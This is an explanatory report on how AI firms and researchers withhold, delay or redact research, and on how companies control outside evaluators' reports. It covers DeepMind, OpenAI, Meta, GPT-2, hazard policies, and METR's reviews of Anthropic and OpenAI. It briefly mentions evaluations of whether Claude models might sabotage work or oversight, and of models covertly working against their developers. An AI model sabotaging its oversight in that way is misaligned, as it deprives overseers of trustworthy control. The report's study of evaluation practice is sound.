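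Brundage may also have put the point mildly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the people who gave input on drafts of the post, according to Meyer. OpenAI had also offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his later work, and he had not yet decided whether to accept. Still, he told colleagues much the same thing in his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduces. He wrote that he would have "more of an ability to publish freely" in the non-profit sector.

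OpenAI didn't contest Brundage's account. Its spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage the chance to have an impact "on a wider scale". His account is the strongest evidence among the statements about OpenAI that review limited what a senior researcher published, because he accepted the need for review and had no evident wish to embarrass the company. It doesn't show whether reviewers refused his papers or he stopped proposing them.

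Meyer connects Brundage's complaint to an earlier quarrel. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, he had criticised Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an OpenAI researcher, so this was not internal review, but researchers who heard about it could reasonably have become more careful with their own drafts.

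**The economic research dispute.** OpenAI's economic research team was part of Brundage's team until shortly before he left, then moved under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the economic team, left in September 2025, and WIRED reported his reasons that December.

WIRED relied on four sources, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other insiders suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on harms such as job losses and preferred to promote good news, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). An example of good news was a report that OpenAI's tools save users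 40 to 60 minutes a day.

None of this identifies a study that OpenAI refused to release. "More cautious" could mean that managers blocked finished papers, asked for softer conclusions, or steered economists towards other questions. A count of blocked papers would include only the first.

At least one other member of the team had left in the preceding months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* attributes both departures to the conflict. But only Cunningham's reasons are on record in any detail, so the other departure only weakly supports the allegation.

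Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in an internal message that WIRED saw. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was also the leading company putting AI into the world and "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should work on solving the problems it publishes about, which would be compatible with publishing about all of them. Or Kwon may have meant that the company should consider the consequences before it publishes a worrying result. The second reading comes close to confirming Cunningham's complaint, though the message records no decision about any paper.

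OpenAI publicly denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered both benefits and possible disruptions. But a company can expand its research and still become more selective about what it publishes. Suppose a team completes four studies in one year, two of them with bad news about jobs, and the company publishes them all. The next year the team completes ten, five with bad news, and the company publishes the five hopeful studies and one of the others. The number of published studies rises from four to six, but the share with bad news falls from a half to a sixth. To test the complaint, an outsider would need a list of all completed studies, including those OpenAI didn't release.

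Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. This reporting line indirectly supports the complaint and matches Kokotajlo's earlier claim that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over publication. It shows that people responsible for OpenAI's public image were in a position to shape economic research, but not how often they did so.

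### Meta

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) had long given its scientists considerable freedom to share their work. In October 2025, The Information reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* that FAIR's research would go through an additional review before publication. Two people described the new rule, and six said that some members of FAIR saw it as a restriction on their freedom.

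The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites six people as sources for the rule itself, but only two people with direct knowledge reported it. Their accounts are still reasonable evidence that a rule existed.

The likely motive was commercial. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and to spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. The Financial Times's sources gave a similar reason for DeepMind's embargo. But none of The Information's sources said the review had blocked, delayed or altered a paper. The rule was only weeks old, so it had had little time to affect many papers. An additional reviewer might also approve nearly everything, in which case the review would mainly add time.

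The change bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013 and was its chief scientist. In September he told colleagues that perhaps he should step down from that position, according to two of the people. The Decoder mentions another grievance, Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, so LeCun's reaction is a poor measure of how strict the review was.

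Discontent about review extends beyond people who fear advanced AI. Kokotajlo and LeCun both objected to greater company control over what researchers publish. Kokotajlo left OpenAI believing that AGI was fairly close and that the company was not ready for it, but LeCun considers such fears overblown, as Goldman notes.

### Anthropic and the reports of 2026

Carlini's farewell post also describes Anthropic, the company he was about to join. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't count training the best models and designing products as research, so it doesn't publish that work, but it treats safety as a problem that all companies share and publishes what it learns about it.

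This was a forecast from a new recruit, who acknowledged that he had received assurances about his own work and did not know whether other people could get them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and eWeek contrasts these warnings with OpenAI's reported caution. The warnings are not evidence about refusals either, because a chief executive can speak freely about a subject while reviewers remain strict about papers on it.

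A rule like the one Carlini describes would also lead to very few blocked papers, because researchers wouldn't draft papers on subjects they know they can't publish on. A company that decided each case separately could keep the same amount of research secret but block a much higher share of papers, so comparing the two companies' rates would be misleading about how much each withholds.

In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described a trend of companies keeping research private that they might once have shared, which was slowing the exchange of ideas between them. This fits the accounts from DeepMind and Meta, but the article gives no count of papers. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, though that dispute is about other people's findings.

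### The reported cases

The table classifies nine claims by the outcome people alleged and the reason they gave. "Climate" means the source described a general difficulty in publishing rather than a particular rule or paper.

| Claim | Who made it | Outcome alleged | Reason alleged | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind requires several approvals and an embargo for "strategic" papers | Scientists among the Financial Times's seven | Delayed | Competitors could benefit | A rule |
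| DeepMind refuses papers with sensitive information about Gemini | Same group | Blocked | Trade secrets | A rule |
| DeepMind held back results unfavourable to Gemini | Same group | Blocked, or delayed without a known limit | Reputation | A subject, without a title |
| DeepMind stopped work on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities | Same group | Blocked | Fear of appearing hostile | A subject, without a title |
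| DeepMind made approval much harder | Carlini, by name | None stated for any paper | Leaders' views on openness and plain wording | A climate |
| OpenAI discouraged papers on AGI risk | Kokotajlo, by name | Deterred | Influence of communications and lobbying staff | A climate |
| OpenAI's constraints limited policy research | Brundage, by name | Deterred or blocked | The company's prominence and its many reviewers | A climate |
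| OpenAI grew wary of bad economic news | WIRED's four sources and Cunningham's message | Deterred or blocked | Advocacy for the company | A climate |
| Meta added a review for FAIR | Two people on the rule, six on the reaction | None yet | Product work and competitors | A rule |

None of the nine claims identifies a paper by title or author. Two give a paper's subject, three describe a rule, and four describe the general climate around publishing. The claims may also overlap, since a single DeepMind paper could have contained both secrets about Gemini and an unfavourable comparison. They therefore can't be treated as nine separate cases or used to calculate the share of papers affected.

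None of the later cases in the table includes an allegation that a reviewer altered a text, although alteration was the most common outcome among the 2020 cases. This is more likely to reflect a difference in the evidence than a shift by companies from rewording papers to refusing them. The later accounts come without drafts to compare, and a former employee recalling years of work is more likely to remember papers that were never published than sentences that were changed.

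## How often has an AI paper been held back or cut because its content was dangerous?

Researchers who complained about review at Google, OpenAI and Meta mostly blamed commercial interests or the company's image. People who hold research back because it is dangerous tend to be more open about it, since caution reflects well on them. As a result, most known cases were announced by the authors or their employers.

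The closest thing to a rate for this kind of withholding comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. In four of those papers (7 percent), the researchers said they had withheld their code or restricted access to it for security reasons.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper on its language model GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset of 8 million web pages. It released a much smaller model instead, because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

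GPT-2 is probably the best-known case of an AI developer holding something back as dangerous, but a tally of blocked or delayed papers would not include it because the paper was public from the first day. OpenAI withheld code and data that could have accompanied the paper and delayed the model, so outsiders could read the test scores but could not check them on the full system.

OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology secret, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, while the field discussed the implications. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It also shared larger versions with selected partners. One reason for the release was that many groups could by then train a similarly capable system,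 so the company's estimate of the danger depended partly on what others could do at the time.

OpenAI released the full model in November, about nine months after the paper. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI later wrote in a comment to a US government agency that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the full model.

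The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, because it mostly concerned the smaller models, which were all the public had until November. The delay may have prevented some harm, or there may have been little to prevent. The November release makes it less likely that OpenAI cited danger to hide a commercial motive, because a company protecting a product would be unlikely to give it to competitors nine months later.

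OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that other developers made similar choices in 2019. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, released a conversational demo based on GPT-2 but decided against releasing the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a comparable model called GROVER and withheld its large versions while they studied how to detect the text it produced.

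*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's staged release as a way to gain time to weigh risks and benefits between releases. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating. Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei co-wrote the original announcement. Brundage later left OpenAI, partly because of its limits on publishing, and Amodei's present company, Anthropic, faced a harder version of the same choice in 2026.

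### Cryptographic weaknesses, published in July and withheld in December

In July 2026, Anthropic published two papers on attacks that its Claude model had found against cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. For a small version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack was on AES, a very widely used cipher, in a form weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling.

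Anthropic withheld very little. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the HAWK paper included full technical details and working demonstration code, and Anthropic also released the reasoning that led Claude to the key idea behind the AES attack. Neither attack threatened a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack was on a version with fewer than the full ten rounds.

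The company did share its results privately first. HAWK's designers received the attack in June, at least four weeks before the public, and US government and industry partners received advance copies. This may not count as a delay in the sense used here, because Anthropic's researchers could have been checking and writing up their results during those weeks. They needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack. They also held back attacks on other ciphers, such as LEA, because they had not finished studying them. An outsider who saw only that a result was missing could easily mistake unfinished work for caution about danger.

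Anthropic ended its July post by asking how researchers should react if a model discovered weaknesses with immediate real-world effects. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a partial answer on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

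The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, yet they withheld far more than one of them, Anthropic, had in July. The clearest difference is that the December findings affect cryptography that people depend on now. Both cases concerned the same subject, so a rule based on subject alone, like Google's list of sensitive topics, would not have distinguished between them.

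This case comes closest to complete suppression of any in which danger was the stated reason. But it may not involve a blocked paper, since neither company mentioned having written one. The length of the delay is also unknown, because the discoveries date from "recent months" and the companies gave no date for publishing the methods. They plan to move their own systems to unaffected cryptography by the first half of 2027, which could eventually make publication safer, but they did not promise to publish then.

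A list of dangerous findings compiled on December 1 would have missed this one. The companies had a practical reason to announce it within days of that date, because the US government had just called for a faster move to the newer standards and organisations everywhere would have to act. Researchers have much less reason to announce a dangerous result when the public doesn't need to do anything about it.

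### Papers with the instructions removed

Outside the large AI companies, authors often make these decisions themselves. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and had an AI agent plan its attacks. They tested it on an isolated network and reported the results in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The public version omits parts of the agent's design, details of its tools and some experimental details that readers did not need. They considered whether removing each detail would stop other researchers from understanding the threat.

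The researchers had sought guidance from several offices at their university and told Canadian government bodies about the threat, and these conversations shaped what they published. They are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the full implementation, including the material removed from the public version. One of the six authors worked at the software company ServiceNow, but the group mentions only the university and governments in its account of the consultations.

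Guan and colleagues also avoided making improvements that would have helped the worm hide, except those they needed to show that the threat was credible. This resembles deterrence, but they were responding to the danger rather than to an objection they expected from a reviewer.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a paper on manipulating AI search engines, reports measurements of how the choice of platform and the volume of posts affect what these systems cite. The authors likewise withheld the templates for generating such posts and other tools that would make misuse easier.

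They justified publishing the rest by arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so would-be manipulators can buy the know-how, while defenders lack figures on how serious the problem is. If that is right, cutting the measurements would have hurt mainly the defenders. The argument would be weaker for the AI worm. Its authors described it as a new class of threat and removed parts of their method as well as their code.

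### The only measured rate

Happe and Cito's audit covers papers from 2023 to 2026, including preprints, whose main contribution was an AI agent able to attack computer systems. They found 35 through a database search in June 2026 and 19 more by following citations of two early papers. Happe classified what each paper disclosed, two language models did the same as a check, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

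| What the authors did with their code | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released it | 21 | 39% |
| Did not release all of it, but printed the prompts used for attacks | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld it or restricted access, citing security | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention whether it was available | 23 | 43% |

The rate is 7 percent if danger was not the reason in any of the 23 papers that don't explain why their code is missing, and 50 percent if it was the reason in all of them. The true figure is probably much nearer 7 percent, because researchers often fail to post code for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. In one comparison, Happe and Cito grouped these 23 papers with the four explicit cases and labelled all 27 "withheld", which would be very misleading as a count of decisions about danger.

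Authors who recognised a danger seldom announced that they were restricting their code because of it. In 31 of the papers, they acknowledged that someone could misuse their system. Authors explicitly said they were restricting code for that reason in only four cases, which is at most about one in eight of the papers that acknowledged the risk.

The audit measures withholding only within papers that appeared, so its 54 papers can't include any that an employer blocked or that the authors decided were too dangerous to post. Its classification records what happened to the code but not who decided, so it can't separate an author's own caution from a company's order.

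Conference rules may also change these figures. In 2026, six leading computer security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that do not meet their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they reduced the risks of their work or list the risks that remain. More authors will then explain why they withheld their code, so the measured rate could rise even if the number who withhold it stays the same.

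### Organisations that keep research private by default

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, stopped publishing its research by default. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release would benefit safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to the possible misuse of AI.

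Under such a policy, an organisation could leave nearly all its results unpublished and accurately report that it had blocked nothing.

Danger was only one of MIRI's reasons for holding back research. Soares worried that insights into making AI safe could also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would. He also thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research.

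The policy was partly meant to make researchers less hesitant to explore ideas. According to Soares, MIRI's researchers "flinch away" from insights whose consequences they have not had time to think through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. If this is typical, a strict rule about publishing can lead people to write less but investigate more. However, the evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, and they had chosen the policy themselves.

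Soares's post also describes a hazard review that ended in approval. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares conceded that some of the institute's fears had looked paranoid or silly on reflection. Such accounts seldom become public, so outsiders know even less about how often reviewers decide a suspected danger is harmless than about how often they act on one.

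Soares expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outsiders could not check his account because most of the work was still private.

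The withheld results may still have been dangerous, because research that fails to make AI safe can contain ideas that would make it more powerful. MIRI didn't say how many results it had withheld or later released. It also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so counting its publications would reveal little about the rest.

Soares had predicted that the policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another drawback. In some research areas, "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at". Other researchers may then spend years on an approach that MIRI has already abandoned.

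Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its rules on infohazards in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), where the term means information that would speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. The policy explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation, so it separates danger from embarrassment more clearly than Google's review did in 2020.

Conjecture classes each project as secret, private or public. Any new technical idea that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. A coordinator who knows about every secret and private project helps assign the levels. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator must justify refusing. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree, so a single member can keep the work unpublished.

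Conjecture justified keeping secrets even from its own staff by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent. Under its policy, employees who don't need to know should ideally not even know how many secret projects exist, so the numerator of any rate is also secret. Each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it, so the coordinator could count the projects, but Conjecture published no outcome figures with the policy.

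### What the known cases leave out

The individual cases differ in what was withheld and for how long:

| Case | Withheld | Who decided | Later released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model, training code and dataset | OpenAI | The full model, after about nine months |
| AI-driven worm, 2026 | Parts of the method and the implementation | The authors, after consulting university offices and government bodies | Access for vetted researchers planned |
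| AI search manipulation, 2026 | Templates and tools | The authors | No plan to release them |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Methods, names of the algorithms and dates of discovery | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | No date given |

All four cases are known because the people who withheld the material announced it. Authors who cut part of a paper have good reasons to say so, since readers will ask for the missing code and a conference may require an explanation. Those reasons don't apply when a whole paper is held back and readers don't know it exists.

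This difference can make blocking look much rarer than cutting, even when the two are equally common. Suppose AI laboratories publish 20 papers in a year with dangerous details removed and block 20 others. If outsiders learn of 80 percent of the cuts but only 5 percent of the blocked papers, they will hear about 16 cuts and one blocked paper.

The most dangerous results may also leave the least public evidence. Announcing that something is possible shows other people where to look, even if the announcement omits the method. Conjecture's policy forbids employees to reveal even that the company is interested in certain published techniques, because the attention could encourage others to use them. An organisation that follows this reasoning will say nothing about the results that worry it most.

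Leaks are unlikely to reveal these cases, because an author who agrees that a result is dangerous has no reason to complain to a reporter. An author who disagrees would have to describe the result to complain, and might then be blamed for any harm that followed. The closest reported case is DeepMind's alleged refusal to publish work on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities, which the company defended as responsible disclosure.

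For these reasons, we can't tell from the short list of cases whether a handful of papers have been blocked or hundreds. A narrower estimate would require records that include refusals. Such records exist for microbiology and for cryptography in the 1980s.

The cases are more informative about the alternatives to blocking a paper. In the GPT-2, worm and AI search cases, researchers published their main findings but withheld something that would have made misuse easier. A reviewer who wants to block a paper as dangerous should therefore be able to explain why removing the operational details would not be enough. Sometimes there is a good explanation, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, where even the name of an affected algorithm could show an attacker where to start.

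None of the four cases includes a report that a company's hazard reviewers overruled authors who wanted to publish everything. The authors made the decision to withhold material themselves in two cases, and in the other two the companies announced it without mentioning any internal disagreement.

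## What changes when an AI company reviews an outside evaluator's report?

When a company edits its own researchers' paper, usually only its employees know what the draft said. When it reviews an outside evaluator's report, the evaluator also knows what the draft said and can tell readers what changes the company asked for. The company still has some influence over the evaluator, since it may pay for the work and can refuse access next time, but it can't fire the report's authors.

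Until 2026, most evaluators tested models from outside the company. Several companies then promised embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company and see internal documents and unreleased models. Embedded evaluators learn far more that a company might not want published, so control over their reports matters more to both sides.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the companies' private talks told Reuters that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

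Both companies worried about their trade secrets, partly because embedded evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This risk is a weak argument for controlling reports, because editorial control only keeps secrets out of the report itself. An evaluator who has memorised a training method can pass it on without publishing anything.

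Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes the Reuters article. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position, though only one of the two sources said so.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods and findings and on what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

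Neither reply flatly contradicts the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it has the right to approve some reports, which come from the evaluators with the least experience of arguing with it. OpenAI's assurance depends on what counts as "large", because cutting one sentence could remove a report's most important number.

Stan also mentions a contract that Reuters saw. According to its text, companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan doesn't name those companies, but the clause suggests that some have accepted much looser terms than Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted in early October.

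Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. This fits Anthropic's reply to Reuters, because METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

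Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, looks more like one of the new firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September and pays for the work, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. If the rule for new firms applies to Faculty, Anthropic also signs off on its reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

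### Who may cut what

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had proposed such standards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. Under their proposal, a company could ask for redactions only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, who had both complained about publication limits at OpenAI.

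OpenAI had described stricter terms a year earlier, in answers to a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Evaluators needed prior approval to publish results from tests they ran before a model's release, but could publish freely about tests on a released model. OpenAI also had "the final say" over what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

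In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of embedded evaluation with four organisations, two of which published their terms in some detail. The nonprofit research lab Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

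| Evaluator | What the company may do | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Testers of unreleased OpenAI models, 2025 | Withhold approval to publish results | Not stated in the survey |
| New firms at Anthropic, 2026 | Review and sign off reports | Not stated in its reply to Reuters |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | See the report early, request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", and bar results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |
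| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Taken literally, the phrase "other non-public information" would let OpenAI request the removal of most of the evidence, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public until the evaluator publishes it. The open letter would have allowed such requests only for listed reasons. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce announced these broader terms.

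Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body outside the company's management will be able to compare them with the public version.

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the ban on results about such models keeps whatever it finds there out of the public report from the start, rather than redacting it later. The ban excludes these results because of their subject alone, whereas Google's list of sensitive topics led to extra scrutiny of a paper.

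A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI a veto over some evidence, although Apollo may announce that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement. This right helps with counting refusals, because Apollo can report ones that would normally go unrecorded.

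A company can also limit what a report covers by limiting evaluators' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors in OpenAI's program had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Transluce has promised to list its declined requests, and that list should show whether limited access seriously constrained its work.

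Reports may be delayed as well as cut. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods", presumably to allow time to fix flaws. Neither Transluce nor Apollo had finished its assessment by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare these terms with a finished report.

### What evaluators have disclosed

METR's published account of one company's review is fuller than most. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk that Claude models would sabotage people's work or oversight and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic then reviewed METR's assessment of that draft, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), before publication, as their nondisclosure agreement required, and made no changes to it.

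In a footnote, METR added that both sides had informally understood the review as a check for leaks of confidential information. It said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made "any other changes we considered problematic". This statement is consistent with METR having made small changes that it thought harmless, but not with the kind of edit that Google's managers asked for in 2020.

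The text did change a lot for other reasons. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version lists 3 and 9. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems, and that some of the remaining issues were new. Without that explanation, someone comparing the two versions might conclude that Anthropic had persuaded METR to drop nearly half its criticism. METR's questions also led Anthropic to investigate one of its statements about how it had trained the model, find that it might be wrong, and revise parts of its report.

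OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5 led to cuts, which Lucas Sato of METR listed in an online comment: details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's "conclusions or tone". Sato considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a formal oversight document, which implies that the same review might be unacceptable for a formal oversight document.

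A cut that doesn't change a report's conclusion can still give readers less reason to believe it. Without the longer extracts, readers can't check METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement.

Such notes are not yet a reliable source of statistics. METR lists ten reports on companies' models or safety work between October 2025 and early November 2026. At least three, the pilot review and two reviews from 2026, include an appendix on how METR worked with the company. The reviews published in March and May also explain how the assessment changed between two versions (METR, 2026; METR, 2026). At least one report, the pilot review, states the result of the company's check of METR's text. These counts are minimums because such notes often sit in footnotes and appendices, and no full tally appears to exist.

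With the GPT-5 report, there are two cases in which METR described how a company's review affected its text. The company removed material in one, and METR reported no effect on its conclusions in either. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Even if companies' reviews changed the conclusions of half of all evaluators' reports, there would be a one-in-four chance that two reports picked at random both had unchanged conclusions. The two cases also aren't a random sample, because an evaluator has more reason to describe a review that went well, and a company could forbid the evaluator to describe one that went badly.

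### Checking a company's redactions

METR also examined what Anthropic had cut from its own risk reports. For *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered how extensive the cuts were, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

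METR found the cuts relatively small and justified on balance. The cuts removed technical details, such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the company hadn't removed anything else.

METR did object to one cut, of information about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between certain models. METR needed this information to judge whether the report's conclusions applied to a newer model. At METR's suggestion, the final version states that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it had used for training. METR agreed that the estimate itself should be left out. This is a clear example of the overlap between trade secrets and facts about risk that Reuters'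 source described.

The second case is more useful as a measurement because METR counted the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as "intellectual property protection". METR thought the label broadly appropriate, although one passage was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth cut to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason.

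METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought one of the redactions was partly avoidable, because Anthropic could have released some of the information with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

A check like this can establish that the marked cuts match the reasons given for them, but not what the company left out before it wrote the draft. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public version. METR published a few facts from those answers itself, including that one of Anthropic's automated checks had failed to run on 4 percent of training environments. It also dropped some objections after private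 correspondence and noted that this was how they were resolved, but readers can't always see what resolved them.

The outside reader may be unable to verify the full version either. For the pilot report, METR could not directly confirm the estimates of effective compute. It also planned to interview employees to check Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

Anthropic chose METR, and METR could comment on the redactions only if it revealed nothing confidential. If a company cut a passage to avoid embarrassment, an evaluator under those terms could say it disagreed but couldn't show readers why. METR's public disagreements suggest it wasn't simply approving whatever Anthropic sent. But it agreed with the main conclusion of both reports, so neither case shows what would happen if an evaluator wanted to publish a finding that would seriously damage the company.

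Companies that invite this scrutiny probably also make more defensible cuts than those that don't. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said evaluators could publish independently, in some cases without its approval. It preferred not to name them, so outsiders can't ask them whether the company ever held them to stricter terms.

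## What do surveys of researchers and counts of published papers show?

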